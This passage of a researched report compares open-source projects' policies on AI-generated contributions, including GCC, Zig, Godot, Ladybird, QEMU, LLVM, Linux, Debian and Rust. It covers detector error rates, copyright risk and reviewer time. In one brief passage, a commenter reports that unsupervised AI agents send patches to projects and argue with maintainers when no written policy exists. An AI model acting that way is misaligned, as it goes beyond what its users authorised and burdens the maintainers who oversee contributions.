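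Tools made for code can fail too. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three of them, along with eight general-purpose LLMs acting as judges, on C++, Java and Python samples from people and seven code generators. Two of the specialised tools, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, were right only half the time because they labelled almost everything AI-generated. At GCC, either one would have flagged nearly every honest contributor's code. The general-purpose LLMs did better, but their reliability depended on the judge, the code generator and the wording of the prompts. Djire also warns that a detector that works on one generation of models may fail on the next, so GCC would have to keep retesting any tool it adopted.

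A detector's overall error rate can hide large differences between languages. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) measured false alarms on human code written before AI assistance was widespread, and found that the rate for the worst language was about ten times the overall rate. False alarms were more common in languages that were rarer in the detector's training data. GCC's Ada front end is written largely in Ada, and its back ends describe processors in a special notation hardly used elsewhere. A general detector could easily do worse on those parts.

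The same researchers found many more false alarms when their software marked individual lines or blocks than when it judged whole files. GCC would often need to judge lines, because most patches change only part of a file and the threshold depends on length. Much of the earlier research avoided this difficulty. According to *AICD Bench* (2026), the only proper benchmark before it required only a choice between human and AI authorship for each sample, but a GCC patch may contain code from both.

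Detectors can also raise more false alarms in use than in testing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a detector on web pages at a setting that had given 1% false positives on benchmark text. On the study's control pages, the false positive rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. The researchers say their method overstates these rates, and they studied prose, not code. Still, GCC couldn't assume that a vendor's advertised error rate would hold for compiler patches.

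Suppose GCC nevertheless found a detector that caught 80% of generated patches and wrongly flagged only 5% of hand-written ones, and used it on 1,000 patches long enough to fall under the ban. If people wrote 940 of them by hand and secretly generated 60, the detector would flag 48 generated patches and 47 hand-written ones, so about half of its accusations would be false. A flag becomes weaker evidence as more people obey the ban. If people secretly generated only 20 of the 1,000 patches, the detector would flag 16 of those and 49 hand-written ones, so about three out of four accusations would be false.

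Frequent contributors would face the greatest risk of a false alarm. Someone who sent 20 long hand-written patches in a year would have a 64% chance of at least one if the errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a detector that misclassifies one person's style would keep doing so. A few honest developers might therefore face suspicion repeatedly while others never did. A maintainer could reasonably use a detector to decide whom to question, but not to reject a patch.

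### What a partly enforced rule can do

People often set rules that they can't fully enforce. *Insincere Rules* (Gilbert, 2015) gives the example of drivers who do 74 miles per hour where the limit is 65. GCC can't measure authorship the way police can measure a car's speed, but most people follow some rules even when nobody is checking. *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (Petridis, 2026) argues that the point of such policy statements is to shape social norms. By that standard, the ban could work without GCC catching anyone, if regular contributors came to regard sending long generated patches as unacceptable.

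The ban also lets a maintainer reject a long, openly AI-generated patch without reading it all or arguing about its merits. Before Rust had a written policy, its developers set up dedicated channels and moderation rules for problems with LLMs. Nelson writes that these channels worked against the project's aim to be transparent and welcoming. With a public rule, newcomers can at least learn in advance what the project will refuse.

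The ban may also stop some automated submissions. The commenter who described unsupervised agents sending patches to popular projects wrote that the agents had so far seemed to follow a written policy when someone pointed them to it, and were more likely to argue when there wasn't one. This is only one person's experience. GCC's policy is on its website, so an agent that reads only the source code may not see it until a maintainer sends a link. The policy doesn't protect against someone who wants to plant a back door in the compiler, since that person would also be willing to lie about using AI.

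On Slashdot, the reader Nurgled argued that such policies are usually meant to shift liability. If someone sneaked in generated code and its real owner complained, GCC would point to its policy and hold the contributor fully responsible. Another reader, gweihir, agreed that GCC could then replace the code and move on. Neither cited a law or a court decision.

The law gives this argument only limited support. In the United States, a company that unknowingly distributed the copied code could still be liable, however clear GCC's policy was, though the policy might reduce the damages it owed. Where a copyright owner qualifies for statutory damages, a court can normally award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The company could cite the ban and the quick removal of the code as evidence that it had not infringed wilfully.

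The copyright owner could also sue the contributor, who copied the code too, but wouldn't need GCC's policy to do so. A distributor that had paid damages might try to recover the money from the contributor because the DCO sign-off was false. However, the DCO contains no promise to compensate anyone, and a volunteer might not have the money. If the code was a long generated test, which GCC knowingly allows, the distributor couldn't argue that the contributor had broken the ban. No court appears to have decided whether an AI policy protects an open-source project.

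### GCC's record since July 2026

There is little public evidence of how GCC has applied the ban. Anyone can search GCC's commit history for Assisted-by tags, but nobody appears to have published a count, and the project doesn't appear to list the patches it has declined under the policy.

One known case shows how hard it is to judge compliance from the outside. Paul Thomas's October log entry credits Claude Haiku but doesn't record what Claude did, though the reviewers may have known more. If Claude wrote a substantial part of the two new functions, GCC should have declined the patch under its rule. If Claude only helped to find the bug, the patch was allowed and didn't need a tag.

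The policy also gives no instructions for generated code that GCC discovers after accepting it. For example, an agent may leave its name in a contributor's own repository, or the contributor may mention using the agent in a blog post months later. Maintainers could easily remove a small fix, but other developers may already have built on a larger change.

GCC's losses from the ban are even harder to determine. The developer who had used an LLM to restart work on Linux system calls announced that the patches would stay private, but most people who give up on a patch don't announce it. There are no clear reports of an established contributor leaving because of the ban. GCC could count its tagged commits before the coming review, but a low number might mean either that few people use LLMs for small fixes and tests or that few of the people who use them admit it.

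## Why have Zig, Ladybird, Godot and others restricted AI contributions?

The official reasons for the restrictions at Zig, Ladybird and Godot have little to do with copyright, though Developpez.com grouped the three projects with GCC. Zig and Godot want their reviewers to spend time on people who may become long-term developers, and Ladybird wants fewer people to be able to change its code. GCC's rule is closer to that of QEMU, which declines generated code because contributors can't be sure of its legal status.

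### Investing in newcomers

Zig is a programming language with its own compiler, so its developers do similar work to GCC's. Its ban was in force by April 2026 and goes much further than GCC's. As of July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* bans LLM-generated code and prose, paraphrases of LLM output, and using LLMs to find bugs, correct grammar or translate. It also bans talking about using chatbots. These rules cover the project's code repositories, chat channel and development forum, with no exception for core developers. Contributors who don't write English may post in their own language and leave readers to translate it. Nelson, by contrast, counts translation among the uses of LLMs that respected the Rust community.

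The wording that Willison (2026) quoted in April was narrower, covering pull requests (patches submitted through a hosting site) and comments on the bug tracker. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of projects that ban AI-generated contributions, confirmed on 12 October that Zig still refused LLM-written patches, and there is no sign of a change since.

Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation explained Zig's ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Helping a newcomer finish a patch often takes a maintainer longer than making the change alone. Zig's developers help anyway, because some newcomers return with better work and eventually build large parts of the project. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because maintainers bet on the person, whatever the first patch is like.

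LLMs made these bets worse. Zig received patches that wouldn't compile and 10,000-line patches from first-time contributors. Some contributors said they hadn't used an LLM, then gave reviewers answers that contained an LLM's mistakes. Cro accepts that this is misuse, and that someone could in theory contribute well with an LLM. But Zig already gets more patches than it can review, so Cro considers it irrational to bet on LLM users when plenty of other people want to contribute.

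Cro also thinks that critics who call Zig's ban unenforceable have missed its point. Undetected AI use matters less to Zig than to GCC. If someone secretly uses an LLM but becomes a dependable developer who understands the compiler, Zig has gained the kind of contributor it wanted, but GCC would still have code that might lack copyright or belong to someone else.

The argument is weaker for people Zig already trusts, since a core developer with years of good work poses little risk. The ban may also keep some useful code out of Zig. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, has its own modified version of Zig. Willison reports that this version compiles Bun four times faster, but that Bun's developers don't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig core contributor has also explained why the project wouldn't accept that code, so the ban may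 not be the only obstacle.

The game engine Godot also wants its reviewers to train future maintainers, but it allows a little more AI use. It had already banned fully AI-generated submissions, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot draws clear line on AI-assisted contributions*. In February 2026 its maintainers complained that poor AI submissions had become "increasingly draining and demoralizing", PC Gamer's *Open source game engine Godot will no longer accept AI-authored code contributions* reports. Open Source For You's *Godot Engine Bans ‘Vibe-Coding’ To Protect Maintainers From AI Slop* (2026) dates the stricter rules that followed to 1 July.

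Godot (2026) announced that people must write all the code and may not have AI generate "substantial pieces" of it. Contributors may use AI for menial tasks, such as code completion and find-and-replace, if they disclose it. Godot bans users from its repository for submitting work produced by autonomous agents or by "vibe coding", which means having an LLM write code that the user barely examines. Contributors also may not send maintainers AI-generated messages, although they may machine-translate text that a person wrote.

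Godot also restricts newcomers, whether or not they use AI. Anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests needs a maintainer's permission to submit a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code. Godot expects them to learn the program by fixing bugs and improving documentation first.

Godot has few qualified reviewers, and AI has increased the number of patches waiting for them. Reviewing is tedious, but volunteers found it rewarding when they were teaching someone who might later become a maintainer. An LLM can revise a patch in response to their comments, but unless the person using it learns from them too, the review doesn't prepare anyone to help with future ones.

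Godot's announcement doesn't list copyright among its reasons for restricting AI contributions. One maintainer worried in a separate forum thread, *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, that code without copyright could end up "poisoning" the engine. Such code would harm Godot less than GCC, because Godot's licence is permissive.

It is unclear whether Godot's core developers use AI for the menial tasks they allow. Godot maintainer Rémi Verschelde described them as "fairly critical" of AI, according to Outlook Respawn. The project promised to reconsider its policy as the tools change, but apparently had not relaxed it by early December.

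### Limiting who may write the code

Ladybird, a new web browser, stopped accepting pull requests from the public on 5 June 2026, whether or not they were written with AI. It doesn't ban AI-generated code. Only the project's maintainers may now change the code, and they use AI tools every day, according to *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026). The project closed all open pull requests from outsiders and won't accept patches by email or other routes.

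Kling's reason is that a large patch is no longer good evidence that its author means well, because AI has made such patches easy to produce. A browser constantly runs code from unknown websites, so a single well-hidden flaw could let an attacker into people's computers. Kling points out that attackers had already patiently earned open-source maintainers' trust in order to abuse it, and that AI makes this faster and easier. Ladybird's concern is who takes responsibility for the code, and Kling writes that whether someone typed it by hand is "beside the point".

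Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests, even small hand-written fixes, but its own developers have used AI to write code. In February, the project used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust, according to Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests*. A developer directed the agents through hundreds of small prompts and required the old and new versions to produce identical output. The translation took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines of Rust. GCC would decline a patch like that even from its most trusted maintainer.

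Ladybird's rule is easier to enforce than GCC's because it depends on who submits the code, which the project can check. But it closes the path from outside contributor to maintainer that Zig and Godot are trying to protect. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's developers started by sending patches to projects they cared about, and the announcement doesn't explain how an outsider could now become a maintainer.

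The rule appears to still be in force. When Ladybird released its first alpha version on 23 November, *Ladybird is now in alpha* (Kling, 2026) asked the public for bug reports and security findings. The next day, Ladybird's home page invited people to test websites and send technical feedback, but not patches.

### Doubts about where code came from

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, bases its ban on the legal status of generated code. Its *Code provenance* page declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". Contributors may still use AI for research and debugging if they keep its output out of the patch. GCC's policy is very similar but makes an allowance for small changes and tests. QEMU contributors can propose exceptions on the project's mailing list, but *Code provenance* listed none in late August 2026.

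QEMU also gives the kind of explanation that GCC left out. QEMU contributors must sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), and the project believes they can't do so properly unless they fully understand the copyright and licence status of their code. It considers that status unsettled for LLM output, because training data often includes code under restrictive terms, and even open-source licences may conflict with QEMU's own.

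Some QEMU developers want to loosen the ban. In late May, Bonzini proposed allowing AI to write tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines (*docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, 2026). Larger contributions would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Bonzini argued that the legal risk now looked smaller because projects that accept AI-assisted work had not run into serious trouble. But an LLM might still copy someone's code, so Bonzini wanted to allow generated code only where QEMU could easily remove it and little else would depend on it.

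This is a good defence of exceptions like the ones GCC adopted two months later. Bonzini's 20-line limit excludes tests, whereas GCC's policy doesn't specify how to count a small fix that comes with a test. The lack of legal trouble is only modest evidence, though, since a copyright owner may take years to notice copied code.

Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, mostly agreed but questioned why individual maintainers should be able to approve larger changes. He argued that a maintainer can choose to take on extra review work, but that a limit meant to reduce the damage from copied code should apply throughout the project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. GCC mostly avoids this dispute because its maintainers can't approve long generated code for the compiler itself. QEMU had not adopted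 the proposal by late August, and Open Source Says No found the ban still in place on 12 October.

The operating system NetBSD has had a similar rule in its commit guidelines since 15 May 2024. The guidelines already told developers who commit someone else's code to ask its author whether they had copied any of it. An LLM can't answer that reliably, so NetBSD presumes that generated code is "tainted", and nobody may commit it without written approval from the core team that runs the project. In May 2026, a participant in the forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?* quoted the rule with that exception included.

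The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, according to Górny's *AI policy approved* (2024). This could exclude a hand-written fix for a bug that an LLM found, although GCC allows such fixes. Heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* lists Górny's reasons as copyright, quality and ethics, including wasted energy and the treatment of workers. The council said it could revisit the ban for a tool that raised none of these concerns, so a more accurate LLM would not be enough. Slopfree Software Index, a list of projects that reject AI-generated code, still included Gentoo in June 2026.

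| Project | Rule | Stated reason | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Declines legally significant LLM-generated contributions | None | Small changes, tests and imported code |
| Zig | No LLM use in project spaces | Finding and training reliable contributors | None |
| Ladybird | Only maintainers may change the code | Security, trust and responsibility | None for outsiders; maintainers may use AI |
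| Godot | No substantial AI-generated code | Reviewers' time and training newcomers | Menial tasks, with disclosure; translation |
| QEMU | Declines AI-generated content | Unclear copyright and licence status | None so far |
| NetBSD | Presumes generated code is tainted | Doubts about who owns the code | Written approval from the core team |
| Gentoo | No content made with AI language tools | Copyright, quality and ethics | None in the council's motion |

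### Codeberg's rule for hosted projects

Codeberg is a nonprofit site where free software projects, including Zig, keep their code. In July 2026 its members voted to change the terms of use to prohibit "vibe-coded projects". *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that the vote closed on 22 July with 358 in favour, 144 against and 14 abstentions. About half of the active members took part.

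Codeberg's rule determines which projects can use its servers, whereas a contribution rule such as GCC's determines which patches can go into one project. Codeberg's rule applies even if a project's only developer is happy to have an LLM write everything, though that developer could move the project to another site. A project written mostly by hand could presumably stay on Codeberg if it accepted an occasional generated patch, but Zig would reject such a patch under its own rules.

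Hosting sites also have costs that a compiler project doesn't. Greshake Tzovaras and two colleagues describe projects with one developer and almost no users that consume as many resources as some of Codeberg's largest communities. Agents on these projects make frequent changes, each of which can set off automated tests, and produce large files for users to download. A type of drive that Codeberg bought for €700 some years earlier now costs €3,700, and the three attribute the increase to demand from AI. They also object to LLMs more generally, because they believe people who generate single-use programs from scratch have less reason to share code and learn from one another.

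None of this would help GCC decide whether it can legally distribute a patch. Hosting a well-written program with clear copyright could still be a poor use of Codeberg's donations.

### Projects that have reconsidered

QGIS, a free mapping program, started with a permissive policy and then considered a ban. In January 2026, as vibe-coded pull requests began to arrive, Even Rouault suggested a policy like LLVM's. Rouault put a version of it to a vote in February (*Call for vote on QEP 408*, 2026), and QGIS adopted it.

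By April, QGIS developers were discussing whether to ban AI-based contributions from everyone except core developers. In *Floating an idea*, Vincent (2026) preferred at least a temporary ban for everyone, citing legal risks that included the chardet dispute and the US Supreme Court's refusal to take up AI copyright. Neither the dispute nor the refusal has settled whether QGIS could lawfully accept generated code. In QGIS's *Tightening AI submission policy?*, a developer later suggested following GDAL, a related mapping library that allows limited LLM use but requires people to be the main authors, to avoid the kind of conflict over AI that had broken out in PostGIS, another mapping project.

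After a mailing list discussion in September, *QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed tightening QGIS's policy to "NOT ALLOWED". QGIS does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

By contrast, Libreboot, a free replacement for the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban on AI-generated code in November. Its new policy aims to reduce such contributions but allows exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

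### How many projects ban AI code?

Nobody appears to have a reliable count of the projects that ban AI contributions. The website Open Source Says No listed 22 on 11 November 2026. Visitors suggest projects by submitting a GitHub link, and software then checks the policy, so the list favours GitHub projects that someone has submitted. The listed projects range from immich, a photo manager that nearly 119,000 GitHub users have starred, to a small component for PHP programs. The maintainers of another, a collection of add-ons for Claude, banned AI-assisted submissions after receiving too many.

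The catalogue's "Banned" label also covers quite different rules. The maintainers of stb, a set of C and C++ libraries, refuse even bug reports that AI has analysed. The PDF project pdfcpu rejects only work that AI substantially created. The ban at Meilisearch, a search engine, covers only "external contributions", so the project's own developers can still use AI, as Ladybird's can. Godot isn't on the list, although its rule is about as strict as pdfcpu's.

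A broader survey, RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), covered 86 major organisations and found 72 formal policies, most of which allowed AI-assisted contributions under some conditions. Complete bans were more common among low-level system projects, where RedMonk says reviewers' time is scarcest. GCC is a low-level system project, but reviewers' time need not be the reason for its ban. QEMU, another such project, bases its ban on copyright.

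RedMonk acknowledges that it missed some policies, and its survey concentrates on well-known organisations, many of which have the resources to write a policy. The thousands of small projects with no policy could behave differently. The survey also dates from early 2026, before Ladybird, Godot and GCC announced their restrictions and before Libreboot relaxed its own.

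## Why have LLVM, Linux and Debian accepted AI-assisted code?

LLVM, the Linux kernel and Debian make contributors fully responsible for their patches, whatever tools they used. Developers in all three projects knew about the copyright problems that Jonathan Wakely raised at GCC, and none of the projects has solved them. Each project leaves the legal judgement to the person who submits the code.

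### LLVM and the cost of a review

LLVM is the project most like GCC, and its C and C++ compiler, Clang, is GCC's main free competitor. LLVM had always received some poor patches and had managed without a formal rule against them. According to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the number of nuisance contributions made with LLMs rose during 2025. LLVM now requires contributors to read and review everything an LLM produced before asking anyone else to look at it.

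LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more work than the contribution is worth. The term comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. If an expert spends three hours checking a patch that speeds up a case nobody uses, the patch is extractive even if it is correct and hand-written. Contributors can fix an extractive patch by making it smaller, simpler or more useful. LLVM's example of a good contribution is a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour.

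A maintainer who thinks a patch breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking why it deserves a review. If the contributor doesn't improve the patch, moderators can lock the conversation. The maintainer doesn't have to prove that anyone used an LLM, so this rule is easier to enforce than GCC's. But the standard reply mentions tool-generated content, so a contributor can still take it as an accusation.

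LLVM also bans agents that act without a person's approval, and review bots that post comments nobody has checked. Contributors may not use AI to fix bugs labelled "good first issue", which are easy problems that help newcomers learn the code. LLVM would therefore refuse an eight-line generated fix for such a bug, which GCC could accept, but LLVM could accept 400 generated lines elsewhere.

LLVM also considered a length limit. The first draft of its policy, posted to LLVM's forum, included a request that newcomers keep patches below 150 added lines, not counting tests. Its author admitted the number was "completely arbitrary", and someone pointed out that a company's new employee might submit a longer patch that colleagues had already reviewed. The final policy only advises newcomers to start small.

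LLVM expects contributors to label substantial generated content to help reviewers, "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". It makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code. It warns that regenerating someone's code with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright, and it will delete any code that breaks this rule.

Missing copyright is less of a problem for LLVM because its licence, a version of the permissive Apache License 2.0, already lets companies put LLVM in closed-source products.

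If an LLM reproduces part of a GPLv3 program, GCC can usually keep the code by adding the right notices. LLVM would have to remove it or get the owner's permission, because it can't put someone else's GPLv3 code under the Apache licence. Christopher Albert expected that any compiler code an LLM reproduced would come from GCC or another free compiler. If so, LLVM has more reason than GCC to worry about copying.

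One participant in LLVM's forum discussion wanted a blanket ban, partly because neither the author nor the reviewer of a generated patch can tell whether it has licensing problems. This is almost exactly Wakely's argument. LLVM's Project Council accepted the policy anyway, citing broad community support and enough effort to address opposing views.

### The kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel's acceptance of AI-assisted code is harder to explain because the kernel, like GCC, is copyleft. It is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, and its contributors or their employers keep their copyrights.

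The Linux kernel's rules came from a consensus at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, according to Levin's patch *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. The kernel's history log shows that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its code, merged documentation on generative AI on 10 February 2026. Contributors could submit AI-generated code but had to add an Assisted-by tag naming the tool and model.

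The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires all code to be compatible with version 2 of the GPL. Only a person may sign the DCO, and that person must review the generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix and test the fix, but must never send anything to the maintainers itself. GCC, by contrast, welcomes a carefully checked AI bug report but declines the accompanying fix if it is long.

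Individual Linux maintainers can be stricter. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* allows them to treat a generated patch like any other, review it last, ask how the model was trained or reject it outright. The document's examples include a source file that a coding assistant generated and a person cleaned up. GCC's policy excludes such a file as "derived from" generated content.

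Many people ignored the Assisted-by rule. On 1 July, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted the tag on 706 commits, about 5% of those in the first test version of Linux 7.2. He wanted the project to enforce the rule or drop it. The same day, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before applying patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, opposed dropping the requirement because the tags were already useful for many patches in his areas.

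By October he had changed his mind. Maintainers meeting in Prague on 8 October agreed to end the requirement, and Sasha Levin sent a patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag. Developers believed AI use was much higher. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately broke it, so maintainers could infer very little from a missing tag.

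The kernel's current document on coding assistants no longer mentions the tag. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) has a slightly misleading headline, because the separate guidelines still ask contributors to explain which tools they used and which parts of a patch those tools affected. At the summit, maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

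GCC made the same tag compulsory in July. If its contributors behave like the kernel's, a count of tagged commits will miss much of the AI use.

### Torvalds's reasons

Laurent Pinchart objected to removing the tag. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he accepted that some developers would always cheat but thought the project should still state what it expects of people.

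Torvalds replied that he didn't understand "this whole idiotic concept" of telling people not to use AI for particular tasks. He wrote sarcastically that, by the same logic, the kernel project could ban compilers to make developers prove they understood their programs by writing them in assembly language, or ban text editors to find out who can write a commit message without making a mistake. He expects developers to do their best and understand what they are doing, and he doesn't think their choice of tools is a good measure of that.

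This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks LLM users are incompetent, but Pinchart's point was about disclosure, which a project can expect without forbidding the tool. The comparison with compilers also fails for copyright, because a compiler adds no creative choices of its own, whereas an LLM may supply most of them and may copy some from another program. Someone can understand a generated function without knowing whether it was copied.

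Torvalds has also used an LLM for his own kernel work. In October he posted ten patches for an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. One artificial test ran 23 times faster, though he expected much smaller gains in real use. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, and he handed the work to another developer.

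### How Linux deals with the copyright problems

The kernel's main safeguard against copied code is the signer's responsibility under the DCO. This is close to what Albert proposed at GCC, and it leaves open Wakely's question of how the signer could know whether code was copied.

Corbet recalled that if a court ruled against a particular LLM, the tags could help developers find the commits it might have "tainted". He wasn't sure this would be useful, and it could only have worked for people who added the tag. Still, the kernel project has given up some of that ability. The mailing list's archive keeps cover letters, but a developer who looks up a line in the source history may find nothing about AI.

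The kernel's documents on AI don't discuss code that nobody owns. LPAR, a blog critical of the October decision, argues that companies could make Linux closed-source because nobody could claim copyright in it without knowing which parts were AI-generated. That goes too far, since developers keep the copyright in what they wrote themselves. The decision could still make lawsuits harder, because fewer records would show which parts to exclude from a copyright registration.

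### Debian's vote

Debian distributes tens of thousands of programs, most of which other projects wrote. Its own developers mainly write packaging, the instructions for building and installing each program, along with some tools and documentation. They voted on AI from 15 to 28 August 2026, with eight proposals and "none of the above" on the ballot. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) includes these five:

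| Proposal | Main rule | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM contributions | Ban them in the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of principles | Not needed, since they would be banned |
| Allow with conditions | Allow them if contributors check the AI tool's terms and the output's licensing | Contributors should disclose significant use |
| Reject as far as practical | Ask people to avoid LLMs, and require them to write messages themselves | Compulsory |
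| Accept for Debian-specific work | Allow them if the contributor understands and can defend the work | Contributors should mark the work |
| Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI tools | Encouraged |

Another proposal, "A cautious approach to generative AI", encouraged contributors to avoid AI where practical but left them responsible for everything they submitted, whatever tools they used.

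Voters ranked the options, and "Responsible use" won because more people preferred it to each remaining rival than the other way round. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* gives these results:

| "Responsible use" against | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Allow with conditions | 203 | 148 |
| A more cautious proposal | 210 | 130 |
| Accept for Debian-specific work | 232 | 115 |
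| "Debian is created by humans" | 251 | 139 |

The closest of these contests was against another proposal that allowed AI. The proposed ban did not reach the majority it needed to change the Social Contract.

Supporters of the proposed Debian ban had made a copyright argument much like GCC's. Debian doesn't accept human-written work whose copyright or licence is unclear, and they saw no reason to make an exception for LLM output. The adopted text leaves open whether such output has copyright or derives from other people's work. It tells contributors to avoid material whose legal status "they cannot reasonably justify", and leaves them to decide what that covers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out the tension between leaving the copyright question open and requiring everything in Debian's archive to have a licence.

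Under the adopted text, contributors must understand, review and test AI output before using it. They should discuss mass changes with other developers first, and should not share private information, such as details of unannounced security flaws, with outside AI services without explicit permission.

A ban would have kept little generated code out of Debian, because even the strictest proposal exempted programs from other projects, much as GCC exempts imported libraries. Debian would still have shipped the Linux kernel, including its AI-assisted patches.

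### Rust's rules for its main repository

Rust falls between these projects and those with bans. The policy that Nelson announced on 5 August covers only the language's main repository, and five Rust teams adopted it. Nelson describes three problems:

- A polished patch no longer shows that its author made an effort or understands the code.
- Easier coding adds to a shortage of reviewers. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests, and reviewers must decide whether each change is a good idea as well as look for bugs.
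- Some people paste reviewers' comments into an LLM and paste its answers back, which wastes the reviewers' time and damages their trust.

Some newcomers proposed risky compiler optimisations as their first contribution. Others offered the result of `git diff --check` as proof that their code worked, although that command mainly looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers. Copyright isn't among the concerns.

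The rules apply to people who submit generated code, report problems they found with an LLM, or quote an LLM directly in an issue or comment. They don't affect people who privately ask an LLM to explain the compiler. Reviewers can close pull requests that break the rules.

Nelson says Rust chose neither a total ban nor free use because the project works by consensus and its members don't agree about AI. No one person can impose a rule like Zig's or an attitude like Torvalds's. The policy is also easier to amend than it was to adopt.

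### Which differences explain the choices?

| Project | Licence | Who owns the copyright | Who contributes | Review capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | GPLv3 | The FSF and contributors or their employers | Many company employees | Few experts in some areas |
| LLVM | Permissive | Contributors or their employers | Many company employees | Scarce |
| Linux | GPLv2 | Contributors or their employers | Many company employees | Scarce |
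| Debian | Varies by program | Varies by program | Mostly volunteers | Scarce |
| Rust | Permissive | Contributors or their employers | Volunteers and employees | 1,281 pull requests waiting |

A project's licence only partly explains its policy on AI-generated code. LLVM's permissive licence helps explain why it worries less about code without copyright, but Linux is copyleft and accepts generated code, while Zig and Godot restrict it despite having permissive licences.

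Copyright ownership may matter more. GCC spent decades collecting signed copyright papers for the FSF, so its developers were used to refusing good code over legal doubts and already had a threshold for legal significance. Linux never asked for such papers. However, QEMU also bans generated code, even though it doesn't collect papers and uses the GPLv2 and the DCO, as Linux does.

QEMU's developers think people can't properly sign off on code unless they fully understand its copyright status, while Linux's developers let people sign off if they accept responsibility for the code. Wakely and Albert also disagreed about what signing off requires. The law is equally uncertain for both projects, so the difference is mostly a choice about how much risk to accept.

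Corporate involvement doesn't explain why these projects are more permissive than GCC, since companies employ many of GCC's developers too, and Debian's volunteers voted to allow AI. Companies can still affect how a rule works. The LLVM participant who wanted a ban imagined a case in which an employee submits a poor AI-generated patch, two maintainers decline to spend time on it, and a coworker whose managers require AI use then approves it.

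All these projects are short of reviewers, but they have drawn opposite conclusions about AI. Zig bans LLMs to save reviewers' time, while LLVM asks contributors to check their work more thoroughly before review. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel also uses Meta's AI to review code.

A ban would probably also disrupt Linux more than it disrupts GCC, because kernel developers already rely on AI assistance. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports 19,671 commits since Linux 7.3, about twice as many as GCC received in a year. In November, Torvalds remarked on the many AI-assisted fixes in a test version of 7.4, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026).

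Who makes the decision also matters. Torvalds uses Claude Code himself, whereas two of the first four members of GCC's working group had already drafted a ban. Debian put the question to all its developers, and most who expressed a preference chose a permissive rule over the stricter alternatives. GCC's steering committee doesn't appear to have polled contributors.
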